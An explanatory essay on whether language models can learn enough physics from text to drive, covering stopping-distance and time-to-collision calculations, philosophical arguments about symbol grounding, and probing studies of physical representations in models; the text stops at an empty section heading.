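# Can language models learn enough physics from text to drive?

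## The physics a driver uses, and what it means for a model to be grounded

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its training text includes physics textbooks, driving manuals, crash reports and forum discussions about winter tyres. A large model can state Newton's laws, explain why ice is slippery and answer an exam question on braking. Researchers have begun to build such models into self-driving systems, where the models describe scenes, interpret instructions and, in some designs, choose the manoeuvre. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) reviews many of these attempts.

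Whether physics learned from text is any use at the wheel depends on what a driver needs physics for. Much of it comes down to two judgements: how much road the car needs in order to stop, and how long it will be before the car hits whatever is in front of it. (Cornering draws on the same supply of tyre grip as braking, a trade-off that engineers draw as a "friction circle".)

### Stopping distance

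Suppose a car is moving at speed v when an obstacle appears. During the reaction time t nobody has braked yet, and the car covers a distance of v·t. Then the tyres start to push back against the road. The largest force they can produce is μ times the load on them, where μ is the friction coefficient, and on a level road that load is the car's weight, mg (m is the mass, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s²). The car has kinetic energy of ½mv² to lose, and friction removes energy equal to force times distance, so

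μmg × braking distance = ½mv²

The mass cancels. The braking part is v²/(2μg), and the whole stop takes

d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

At 50 km/h a car moves 13.9 metres every second. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, it travels 20.8 m before the brakes act. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.7, braking takes another 14.0 m, for a total of about 35 m. On ice with μ = 0.1, braking takes 98.3 m, for a total of about 119 m. The same calculation at half and at twice the speed gives the following distances in metres.

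| Speed | Reaction, 1.5 s | Braking, dry (μ = 0.7) | Total, dry | Braking, ice (μ = 0.1) | Total, ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 10 | 4 | 14 | 25 | 35 |
| 50 km/h | 21 | 14 | 35 | 98 | 119 |
| 100 km/h | 42 | 56 | 98 | 393 | 435 |

Doubling the speed doubles the reaction distance and quadruples the braking distance. Braking takes seven times as far on ice as on a dry road, while the reaction distance stays the same. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the car covers more than half of its stopping distance before it begins to slow, so the main danger is deciding late. On ice at the same speed, the reaction distance is only about a sixth of the total, and the main danger is misjudging μ.

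Elsagheer Mohamed, Alshalfan and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Driving Distance and Speed for Collision Avoidance in Connected Vehicles*, use the same equation with a term for the slope of the road. They split an alert driver's reaction time into 0.5 s to think, 0.2 s to get a foot onto the pedal and 0.3 s for pressure to build in the brakes. For a car that brakes automatically, they set the driver's share of this time to zero. A language model in the control system adds some delay back. At 50 km/h, the car travels almost 14 m during each second of computing, which is as long as the entire braking distance on a dry road.

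Elsagheer Mohamed and his co-authors also write that braking distance grows in proportion to the vehicle's mass. This is consistent with the derivation above because their example fixes the braking force at 1,500 N, which slows a 750 kg car at 2 m/s² and a 1,500 kg car at only 1 m/s². Mass affects braking distance when the brakes are the limit but not when the tyres are, and in an emergency stop in an ordinary car the tyres are usually the limit. Both claims are common in print, mostly without the condition attached, so anyone who learns about braking from reading has to work out which one applies.

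### Why the friction coefficient is the hard part

Every car measures its own speed, and g does not change, so the remaining unknown is μ, the coefficient of friction. It depends on both the tyre and the surface, although tables list one value for dry asphalt and another for ice. *Primer on Friction*, an appendix in a volume from the US National Academies, notes that different measuring devices report different coefficients for the same stretch of surface. The value also changes with the car's speed and with slip, which is how much more slowly the tyre's surface turns than the road passes beneath it. A worn tyre on smooth wet pavement loses a lot of grip as speed rises.

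Braking tests show how wrong a table value can be. Kurczyński and Zuska (2022), in *Analysis of the Impact of Invisible Road Icing on Selected Parameters*, had a driver take a Ford Transit minibus to about 50 km/h and brake as if to avoid a crash, ten times on each of three surfaces. They recorded speed and deceleration and used these to calculate braking distance. On dry asphalt the minibus slowed at 8.21 m/s² on average and needed 12.39 m to stop. On black ice, a film of frozen water too thin for the driver to see, it slowed at 2.27 m/s² and needed 46.44 m. Dividing deceleration by g gives a rough value of μ, about 0.84 for the dry asphalt and 0.23 for the black ice.

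The ice in this test had more than twice the grip that the worked example assumed, and the van stopped in less than half the distance. Other sources support the lower figure. Elsagheer Mohamed and colleagues use 0.1 for an icy road, and *A fuzzy system for detection of road slipperiness in Arctic snowy conditions* gives 0.1 to 0.15 for black ice, though for a sliding block rather than a car tyre. The ice itself probably explains part of the difference. Kurczyński and Zuska's layer was thin, the air was at about −1 °C, and the tyres broke the layer up as the runs went on. When they repeated the test from 30 km/h on the same ice, deceleration was higher, at 2.87 m/s². They suspect that the earlier runs had damaged the surface, so repeated braking may have changed μ over the course of one morning.

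The rule of thumb that wet roads are more slippery than dry ones can fail on a particular road. Elsagheer Mohamed and colleagues follow the rule and give wet asphalt less grip than dry. But in Kurczyński and Zuska's minibus tests, the braking distance was slightly shorter on their third surface, asphalt that was wet but free of puddles, than on dry asphalt (11.06 m against 12.39 m). They suggest that the water had cooled the tyres or washed off dust. They tested one vehicle on one track, and they say that the results do not carry over to every minibus. Still, a driver always has to deal with a particular road as it is that day.

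### Time to collision and the growing image

The second judgement is of *time to collision*, the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the car ahead is 30 m away and moving 10 m/s slower, the time to collision is 3 s. This figure applies to a single instant and is correct only if neither car changes speed, so the driver has to keep recalculating it.

A computer with a laser range-finder can do that division directly, but human drivers seem to use a different method. Wann's (2024) review of research on human steering and braking, *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*, describes people as poor judges of distance, whose depth information from having two eyes fades quickly beyond about 10 m. They are alerted mainly by *looming*, the growth of an object's image as it approaches.

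Looming is enough to get the time without the distance or the speed. An object of width W at distance D fills a visual angle of roughly W/D. If the gap closes at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of W·v/D². Divide the angle by its rate of growth and the width cancels, along with one factor of distance:

(W/D) ÷ (W·v/D²) = D/v

which is the time to collision. For a car 1.8 m wide in the example above, the angle is 0.06 radians, it grows by 0.02 radians per second, and the ratio is 3 s. The driver needs to know neither how wide the car is nor how far away. Psychologists call this ratio *tau*.

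Tau equals the time to contact only while the speed of approach stays constant, as *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control* sets out. The image must also be growing fast enough for the eye to notice. This condition matters in *Visual, auditory, and audiovisual time-to-collision estimation among participants with age-related macular degeneration*, because loss of central vision makes the growth harder to detect. The rate of growth falls with the square of the distance, so at the same closing speed, the image of a car 40 m away grows at a quarter of the rate of one 20 m away. *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* describes an experiment designed around the difficulty of noticing slow growth. Participants watched a picture of the back of a car, sized as if it were 20 m or 40 m away, and pressed a key as soon as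 they saw it coming closer. The picture grew as it would if the car ahead were slowing gently, at 0.7 m/s², with no brake lights. Wann's example is a driver in a queue who knows the make, model and colour of the car in front but does not notice that they are rolling towards it.

Tau can also guide braking. If a car slows at a constant rate a and comes to rest exactly at the obstacle, then v² = 2aD at every moment, so tau is D/v = v/(2a). Since v falls by a every second, tau falls by exactly half a second per second. D. N. Lee proposed in 1976 that drivers might brake so as to hold that rate of change at −0.5. *Visual Control of Braking* tested this on people who watched a simulated approach to an object and worked a brake. Sometimes the object stood on a chequered floor, which gave clues to distance, speed and size, and sometimes there was no background and they had only the growing image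 to go by. Tau's average rate of change while they braked was −0.51, and the floor made no overall difference.

This is good evidence that people can brake well without knowing the quantities in the stopping formula. But their braking still depends on μ, because holding tau's rate of change at −0.5 requires a particular deceleration, which the tyres may not be able to supply. A car heading for a stationary obstacle has to begin full braking while the time to collision is still at least v/(2μg). At 50 km/h that is 1.0 s on the dry road of the worked example and 7.1 s on its ice, even though the obstacle's image grows in the same way in both cases.

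### Stating, estimating and acting

The formula and the growing image show that the word "physics" often covers three separate abilities. The first is stating a law, such as writing down d = v·t + v²/(2μg) or explaining that braking distance grows with the square of speed. The second is estimating the law's quantities in an actual scene, such as how fast the gap to the van ahead is closing or how slippery the next bend is. The third is acting on the estimate in time, with the right pressure on the brake.

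People often have one of these abilities without the others. Most drivers stop at junctions every day but could not derive the stopping formula, which a physics student who has never driven can derive in a minute. There is no reason to expect the abilities to appear together in a machine, and a high score on one is weak evidence about the others. Much of an experienced driver's knowledge is *sensorimotor knowledge*, gained by sensing the world while acting in it, such as how a particular pedal responds or how the steering feels just before the front tyres lose grip. Some of it is *intuitive physics*, the everyday ability to predict how things will move, fall and collide without calculating. Written text describes both at length, but reading about a skid does not involve feeling or controlling one.

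*Grounding* is the connection between a model's internal symbols and the things in the world they are about. How symbols could acquire this connection is an old dispute in philosophy, called the symbol grounding problem. For driving, a modest working definition is mostly enough. A model's concept of "slippery" is grounded to the extent that it tracks the real grip under the car and changes what the car does. If a model describes black ice well but plans the same braking point on every surface, its concept of "slippery" is poorly grounded.

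### Kinds of model and kinds of test

Very few driving systems use a plain language model on its own. A *vision-language model* (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video as input. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a VLM trained further to output actions, which for a car are a path to follow or settings for the steering, throttle and brake. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, often given some action. For example, it might predict what the camera will show two seconds from now if the car brakes. Researchers disagree about whether a language model contains anything like a world model.

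A *low-level controller* normally sits between any of these and the wheels, and is the conventional software that turns a requested path, speed or steering angle into motor and brake commands. Its role matters when judging a report that a language model drove a car. In the minibus tests the anti-lock brakes were on, so even the human driver only had to press the pedal hard while software managed the slip at each wheel. A model that outputs only "slow down" likewise leaves most of the tyre physics to other software.

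Tests also differ in whether the model's actions affect what it sees next. An *open-loop test* compares the path a model plans with a recorded one, usually a human driver's, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. If the model steers slightly wide, the next frame still shows the view from the human's correct position. In a *closed-loop test*, the model's actions move the car, in a simulator or on a road, and so change what it sees. Small errors can then build up, and braking late has consequences. The tau experiment was closed-loop because each press of the brake changed the picture. Only a closed-loop test measures whether the model acts in time. According to Ferrag and colleagues, DriVLMe, a driving agent built on a language model, was competitive in both kinds of test, but it took unacceptably long to compute and had trouble when its surroundings changed suddenly.

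### Isolating what comes from text

If we tested the best language model available and found that it could drive, we still wouldn't know whether it had learned the physics from text alone, because the leading models of 2026 also train on images. Its ability to judge a closing gap, for example, might come from sentences about traffic, pictures of traffic, or both.

A text-only test can't show that a model learned its physics from text if the model was also trained on images. *AgentDrive* includes 100,000 multiple-choice driving questions, posed entirely in text, and Ferrag and colleagues ran fifty models on them. Those models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were both trained on many images. The scores measure what a model can do with a written description of a scene, regardless of whether it learned to do so from text or images.

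That leaves three indirect methods, each with a weakness. The first is to study models trained only on text. Anything such a model knows must have come from text, but many of these models are old or small, so their failures may reflect their size rather than the limits of learning from text. The second is to withhold an input, such as the picture when asking a VLM about a road scene. DriveBench, a test that Ferrag and colleagues survey, evaluates twelve VLMs under 17 conditions, which include clean images, corrupted images and one text-only condition. If a model's answers barely change without the picture, it was not relying on the picture, but its background knowledge could still have come from either text or images it saw in training. The third and cleanest method is controlled training, in which researchers train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text, images and driving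 data and compare the results. It is also the most expensive, so the models tend to be small.

### What "usable" means

To be usable at the wheel, physical knowledge has to be correct, quantitative and timely. To be correct, the model must square the speed in the right place and know when mass matters. It also needs numbers: it is true that ice increases stopping distance, but a driver at 50 km/h can't work out from that alone whether to brake 14 m or 98 m before the junction. The answer must also come in time, because at 50 km/h a two-second delay means the car has travelled another 28 m.

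The last condition is that the model be tied to this car on this road, and this is where learning from text is weakest. Even a car's own instruments have difficulty measuring the available friction. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, points out that it can generally be observed only at the limit of the tyre's grip. In gentle driving the tyres use a small part of the available friction, and the sensors pick up little about the rest. Ojala's method therefore analyses recorded data after the drive. It keeps only the moments when a tyre was slipping hard, calculates the friction coefficient μ from the forces, and estimates μ statistically for the stretches in between.

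## Philosophical arguments about whether text can carry physical knowledge

Even a car with many sensors struggles to measure road friction, and a model trained only on text has no sensors. Some researchers argue that when such a model uses the word "friction", the word does not refer to friction. This argument, which is older than language models, implies that the model's fluent answers about black ice get all their meaning from the people who read them.

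### The dictionary

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, posed the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990 as a challenge to the AI of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his thought experiment, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more entries, so the learner can find out which strings of characters go with which others, but never what any of them refers to in the world.

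The argument assumes that the system has access only to symbols, and that the meaning of a word like "ice" includes a link to actual ice. Its key premise is that relations among symbols can't supply this link, however many relations there are. One defence of this premise is that many different worlds would fit the same set of relations. For example, if every length doubled, speeds and g would double too, and braking distance would still equal v²/(2μg), so the stopping formula alone doesn't determine how long a metre is. More text, such as "a metre is about one long stride", can help only if the reader knows what a stride is.

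Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to the senses through stored traces of how objects look and learned detectors for the features that distinguish a category. He expected neural networks to be good at learning these features.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models, which they define as systems trained only to predict strings of text. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its *form*. They define meaning as the relation between expressions, such as "Open the window!", and the intents that speakers use them to convey. They argue that because training text contains only form, a system cannot learn from it which intent belongs to which expression.

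Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. It handles small talk well. Then the other castaway describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it just replies, "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give her any useful advice. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

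The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so in their version the castaways may never notice the switch. The claim about meaning could still be true, since a perfect impostor might mean nothing by its messages, but this would matter little to a castaway who got a working catapult from the exchange.

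### What Harnad allows

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) returned to the problem in a long written exchange with GPT-4, whose abilities had surprised him. To explain them, he speculated that language on the scale of a model's training data may contain "benign biases", regularities that steer the model towards sensible output. For example, the sentence "The cat is on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat, but patterns across an enormous number of sentences might resemble patterns in the things they describe. If so, sentences about speed, rain and crashes could together preserve much of how the three are related.

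Harnad still holds that GPT-4 has no grounding at all. People ground some words directly, by sensing things and learning from what happens when they act on them. They ground others indirectly, through definitions that use words they have already grounded. Harnad and his colleagues found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, though he warns that people need to ground many more than that. A person who has grounded enough words can learn by reading, but a text-only model has no grounded words to start from. In his view, its words depend on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, just as a dictionary's words depend on the people who compiled it.

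Harnad's example of direct learning is a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some edible and some poisonous. Alone, the castaway has to find out which are which by eating them. A companion who already knows can explain the difference in a sentence, provided that they share a language and the castaway can recognise the features described. Drivers learn in this way when someone tells them that bridges ice over before the road on either side. They don't have to skid to learn this, but they do have to be able to recognise a bridge. A text-trained model could store the same warning, but something else, such as a camera, would have to detect the bridge. On Harnad's view, text can therefore carry plenty of physical knowledge, as long as the reader has some other way to recognise bridges and ice.

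He adds that a description doesn't have to be complete if it separates the things a learner might confuse. This can be hard to do on the road. Black ice looks much like wet asphalt, but Kurczyński and Zuska's minibus needed about four times the distance to stop on the ice.

### Cats, barometers and uranium

The main replies start from the fact that text has causes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing shapes what happens inside a model when it processes the word "cat". A symbol can also represent something that did not cause it. A barometer reading, for example, represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

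Goldstein and Levinstein think a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of world produces the messages it intercepts, much as scientists did about things too small to see. They concede that there is little direct evidence of language models doing this explicitly. But they think training could push models in that direction, because some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook.

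Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that representation requires more than a causal chain, since smoke carries information about fire without representing it. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and focus on *referential grounding*, the link between a representation and the thing it is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that choice but holds that the problem remains unsolved. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training has preserved it for that reason. This history makes error possible. For example, cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

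Text can supply the information second-hand. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because they learned about it from others. The history of selection comes mainly from fine-tuning, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours those they judge to be true, among other qualities. Training preserves a state that helps the model give true answers about ice because that state carries information about ice. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) keeps the conclusion that a model can meet both conditions without images or a body.

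The raters are a weak point in this argument. Someone who rates an answer about braking on ice often relies on what they have read, so training favours what raters believe about ice. If they believe that a heavier car always needs more road to stop, the model learns their mistake.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images don't guarantee referential grounding either. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Its training doesn't reward it for being right about the world beyond that match, so on their account it lacks the grounding that a fine-tuned text-only chatbot may have. Adding a robot body may not help either. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and other software carries them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's contact with apples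 doesn't change the model.

A general-purpose language model that sends commands to a car's controller is in much the same position as the one in SayCan. In a later post for the Brains Blog, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this arrangement with recent vision-language-action (VLA) models for robots, whose training links what the system senses and does with whether it succeeds. Whether a driving VLA fits that description would depend on its training. A model that learns to copy recorded human paths is rewarded for matching the path, which is not quite the same as being rewarded for stopping in time.

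Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people sense and do over their lifetimes, and a neural network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have far richer data than a language model, but it too would never have touched anything. They conclude that the two differ in how much information about the world their data contain, and they accept that text contains much less. On this view, whether a language model can learn enough physics to drive depends partly on how much people have put into words about grip, braking and closing speed.

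### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a person's situation, h, to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable texts and draws conclusions, which form the set P_human(h). On the model's route, the person writes a prompt and reads claims into the reply, which form the set P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

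P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that it contains no claim that a well-informed reader could not have drawn from the texts. People also have a direct connection to the world through experience, and the model's route has nothing like it. Floridi and colleagues answer the vector grounding argument by saying that human writers made any link there is between a model's internal states and the world, and that the model only inherits it. They extend this to photographs, which they regard as more human-made content, and to robots, which process digital representations of sensor data.

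Their definition explains well what a driver can't learn from text. Published friction coefficients for black ice run from about 0.1 to 0.23. A careful reader can conclude only that the coefficient of the ice ahead is probably in that range, though a driver can narrow the range by touching the brake. A model that answers "0.15" has gone beyond the texts, and by this definition it has hallucinated even if 0.15 turns out to be right.

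Floridi and colleagues are less convincing about robots. They count a human driver as being in touch with the world, but not a robot, because only the driver has experiences, though they admit that philosophers still dispute whether better sensing and movement could ever be enough. But a wheel-speed sensor turns the motion of a wheel into a number, much as the nerves in a driver's foot turn pressure into electrical pulses. Stopping a car doesn't require experiences, as long as that number changes when the road does.

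### Meaning and fitness for use

A model's words can have meaning even if its knowledge is not good enough to act on, but much of this debate conflates meaning with usable knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière write that accuracy is irrelevant to grounding, since a prey animal that keeps detecting predators where there are none still represents predators. By the same standard, a model's phrase "braking distance" could refer to braking distance even if the model got the figure wrong every time.

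A system can have usable knowledge without understanding what words mean. Floridi and colleagues expect ungrounded models to be reliable on many subjects, and an anti-lock braking controller manages wheel slip although nobody thinks it understands the term "wheel slip". Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have stable dispositions to act.

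In the uranium example, someone who has read about enriched uranium can talk about it, but probably can't tell whether the lump of metal on the table is enriched. Similarly, black ice has caused people to write about it, but none of the model's training text was caused by the ice on this bridge this morning. At best, the causal replies show that text can give the model a concept of low grip. To drive, the model must also recognise low grip when it meets it, and the information for that must come from the car at the time. It could arrive as text, such as a line in the prompt giving the air temperature and the slip at each wheel.

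### Knowing that and knowing how

Even with that information, the model might not be able to drive. In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished *knowing that* something is so from *knowing how* to do something. A person can know that braking distance grows with the square of speed without knowing how to stop smoothly at a line. Ryle argued that know-how can't consist in consulting facts, because people can consult facts well or badly. If doing it well required consulting further facts, nobody could ever start. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, namely that a particular method is a way to do it. They added that the person must grasp this fact in a practical manner, which arguably restores much of Ryle's distinction.

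Braking illustrates how much the distinction proves about driving. Stopping from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 24 m. Suppose deceleration is proportional to pedal pressure, a = k·p, and a driver has read this but must guess k for an unfamiliar car. If the brakes are a fifth weaker than guessed, the car slows at only 3.2 m/s² and stops after 30 m, 6 m too far. The driver could have found k with one trial press. A driver who had read nothing would have needed several just to learn that the relation is linear. A driver can also stop without working out k, by watching the obstacle's image grow and pressing harder whenever the gap is closing too fast.

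In this example, practice only calibrates what the text has taught. Real brakes are less predictable, and near the limit of grip something has to react within a fraction of a second, too quickly to reason in sentences. Ryle's point matters in practice here. But cars already have anti-lock brakes and other low-level controllers for such moments, so a language model may not need that skill itself.

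A teenager who learns to drive from reading and a few lessons has already spent years walking, cycling and catching balls. A text-trained model has no such background, so the teenager's success doesn't show that reading and a few lessons are enough for a model. The distinction between knowing that and knowing how gives a reason to expect that a model will also need feedback to learn how a particular car responds, though it doesn't prove that text cannot teach driving.

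### What each position predicts

None of these philosophical works discusses driving, so their predictions about it are partly inferred. Bender and Koller would expect a model to do well on familiar questions and badly on physical situations that resemble familiar ones only in their wording. They cite a test on which BERT, an earlier language model, scored well until researchers balanced the wording so that certain words no longer gave away the answers. Its score then fell to chance. Harnad's position is consistent with a model giving good written answers, but it implies that a model with no sensory contact with the world can't apply them to an actual road.

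If Goldstein and Levinstein are right, researchers should find states inside text-only models that track physical quantities, and altering those states should change the models' answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière would expect the same. They argue that pictures add information but don't necessarily make a model's words refer to things in the world, and that training that depends on the outcomes of actions matters more.

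Floridi and colleagues predict that models will answer reliably where good texts are plentiful and agree with one another, and fail elsewhere. They also predict gaps between human and model concepts that images don't close. Their view of grounding itself is hard to test by driving, because if a model with cameras drove perfectly, they could call that a more sophisticated circumvention of the grounding problem.

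The two readings of know-how are easier to tell apart because they imply different amounts of practice. If driving skill is wholly separate from knowledge of facts, a model that has read about driving should need as much practice at the controls as one that has not. If practice mainly calibrates that knowledge, the model that has read about driving should need less.

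## Studies of what language models represent about the physical world

Researchers can check some of these predictions without putting a model in a car. They can compare how models and people describe physical things, or look for physical quantities in the numbers a model computes as it reads.

### Rating words

Psychologists often study concepts by having people rate words on numerical scales. The Glasgow Norms contain 829 people's ratings of qualities such as how good, exciting or large a thing is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. "Brake" would presumably score highly for the foot and leg.

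Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same instructions and had them rate 4,442 words. Both models ranked words from bad to good very similarly to people, with correlations above 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). For ratings of foot and leg actions, the correlation with people's ratings was only 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

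*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, added Google's PaLM and Gemini. It also used a fairer target than perfect agreement, since people disagree with one another about these ratings. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

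| Kind of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor (such as good or bad, size) | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory (such as touch, sight) | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor (such as hand and arm, foot and leg) | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

They also compared how words group together when several scales are considered at once. For example, pasta and roses both smell strongly, but people place pasta closer to noodles because of its taste and appearance. The OpenAI models' groupings were slightly less humanlike on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, and much less humanlike on the motor scales. But the Google models did about equally badly on the sensory and motor scales.

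Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images as well as text, matched people better on visual scales than GPT-3.5 and PaLM did. In the 2023 version, the correlation with human ratings for sight was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. The more closely a scale was related to sight in the human ratings, the more GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5 (a correlation of 0.77 across 18 scales). When Xu and colleagues repeated the calculation with scales unrelated to sight as the reference, the pattern weakened or disappeared. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI has not published, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from images.

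A model with a perfect score on these ratings for feet and legs would have learned that people brake with their feet, but not how hard to press. Still, the low scores suggest that people leave much of their bodily experience out of what they write. That gap would be serious for a model that had to work a pedal by feel, but it matters less for one that only requests a deceleration and leaves the brakes to a low-level controller.

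### Listing properties unprompted

A model may have knowledge that it uses only when a question requires it. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested this with abstract words such as "justice" and "theory". They asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 nouns. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: sensory or motor, emotional or internal, social, and mere word association. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier study of people.

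The correlation between a model's pattern of answers and the human pattern never exceeded 0.38, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models produced more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. They listed roughly as many sensory and motor properties, but often for different words. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. A second experiment with different words and categories gave nearly the same result.

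The models did much better when asked directly for ratings. Chlapanis and colleagues had them rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to touch or movement. The best model reached a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, compared with about 0.87 between people. On this task, larger models did perform better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78.4% of the human level when rating words but only 31.8% when listing properties.

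If physical knowledge behaves the same way, a model might answer correctly when asked whether a bridge could be icy, yet plan a route over it without considering ice. This is only an analogy, because thinking of properties of "justice" is very different from choosing a braking point, and listing different properties from other people isn't a mistake in the way that misjudging a stopping distance is. But the result is a reason to test driving models on hazards that the prompt doesn't mention.

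### Probes and their weakness

As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers to see whether some quantity can be read from them. Suppose a model reads thousands of descriptions of cars whose speeds the researcher knows. The researcher looks for weights w₁, w₂ and so on that satisfy

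w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … ≈ speed

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations. If the same weights work on new descriptions, the activations contain information about speed. Researchers often report the fit as R², which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average.

A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the information. An engine's exhaust pipe gets hotter as the engine works harder, so the pipe's temperature can indicate how hard the engine is working, but cooling the pipe wouldn't make the engine work less. Activations might likewise carry a car's speed only because the speed was in the text. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes, or at least calculate how sensitive the answer is to them.

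Chlapanis and his co-authors found a pattern of activations in a small model, Gemma 3 4B, that tracked human sensory ratings. When they artificially strengthened this pattern, the model listed 5.3% more sensory and motor properties. In this model and a larger one from the same family, some patterns matched human ratings better than the models' own written ratings did. The researchers treat these results as exploratory.

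Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how a link between words and scenes forms during training. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what was happening at the time. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech, so a model had no initial reason to connect a book in the scene with the spoken word "book". They measured the connection by averaging

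log [P(word | matching scene) ÷ P(word | different scene)]

over 100 nouns. A positive average means that a book in the scene makes the spoken word "book" more likely. The average became positive during training, by more than the frequency with which the two codes appeared together could explain. The researchers traced the effect to a few components in the middle layers that carry information from the scene to the point where the model is about to produce the word. They found similar results when they replaced the written notes with photographs.

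The experiment is relevant to Harnad's argument that a reader needs a way to recognise the things that words describe. A model trained only to predict the next word can learn to connect a word with part of a scene, if it is given the scene. But the experiment was about naming, and a model that can connect "ice" with a shiny patch in a photograph still has to learn how ice affects braking.

### Energy in a model's activations

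In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for physical quantities in Qwen3-14B, a text-only language model. They simulated three masses joined in a row by two springs and wrote the masses' positions at successive moments as text. The prompt explained what the numbers were and asked the model to continue them. At each new moment, the researchers supplied the correct positions of two masses, and the model predicted the position of the third. The model had no extra training for the task.

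The predictions improved as the number of past moments in the prompt increased from 32 to 512. Song and his co-authors then compared individual activations with the system's energy. A moving mass has kinetic energy, and a stretched or compressed spring stores potential energy. The prompt listed only positions, so the model would have had to infer anything it represented about energy.

Some activations correlated with kinetic energy, potential energy and the difference between them. The correlations were weak in the early layers and strongest in the middle ones. They grew as the input covered more of the motion, and they were stronger in larger Qwen3 models, across sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The correlation with total energy was lower, partly because total energy stays constant throughout each run, but it was still well above the correlation with random numbers of similar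 size. Two other model families, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, showed different patterns across their layers.

To find out whether the model used these activations, Song and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each one would affect the probability of the predicted digits. In successful predictions, activations that tracked energy more closely tended to have more influence, especially in the middle layers. They found no such relation for activations that tracked the third mass's position or velocity, or in failed predictions, where the model's output collapsed to a nearly constant value.

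This is some of the best evidence that a text-trained model can form a representation of a physical quantity that nobody gave it, as Goldstein and Levinstein's position predicts. But the comparison used only 20 successful and 20 failed runs, and all the failures were of one kind. The researchers calculated the influence of the activations but did not alter them. Energy rises as the masses swing more widely, so an activation that tracked the size of the swing would also correlate with energy.

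The experiment suggests that a model could learn something about a car's motion from numbers in its prompt, such as recent speeds and brake settings. But the model tested needed a long record to predict well, and a driver in a skid may have only a second or two to react.

### Separate neurons for physical reasoning

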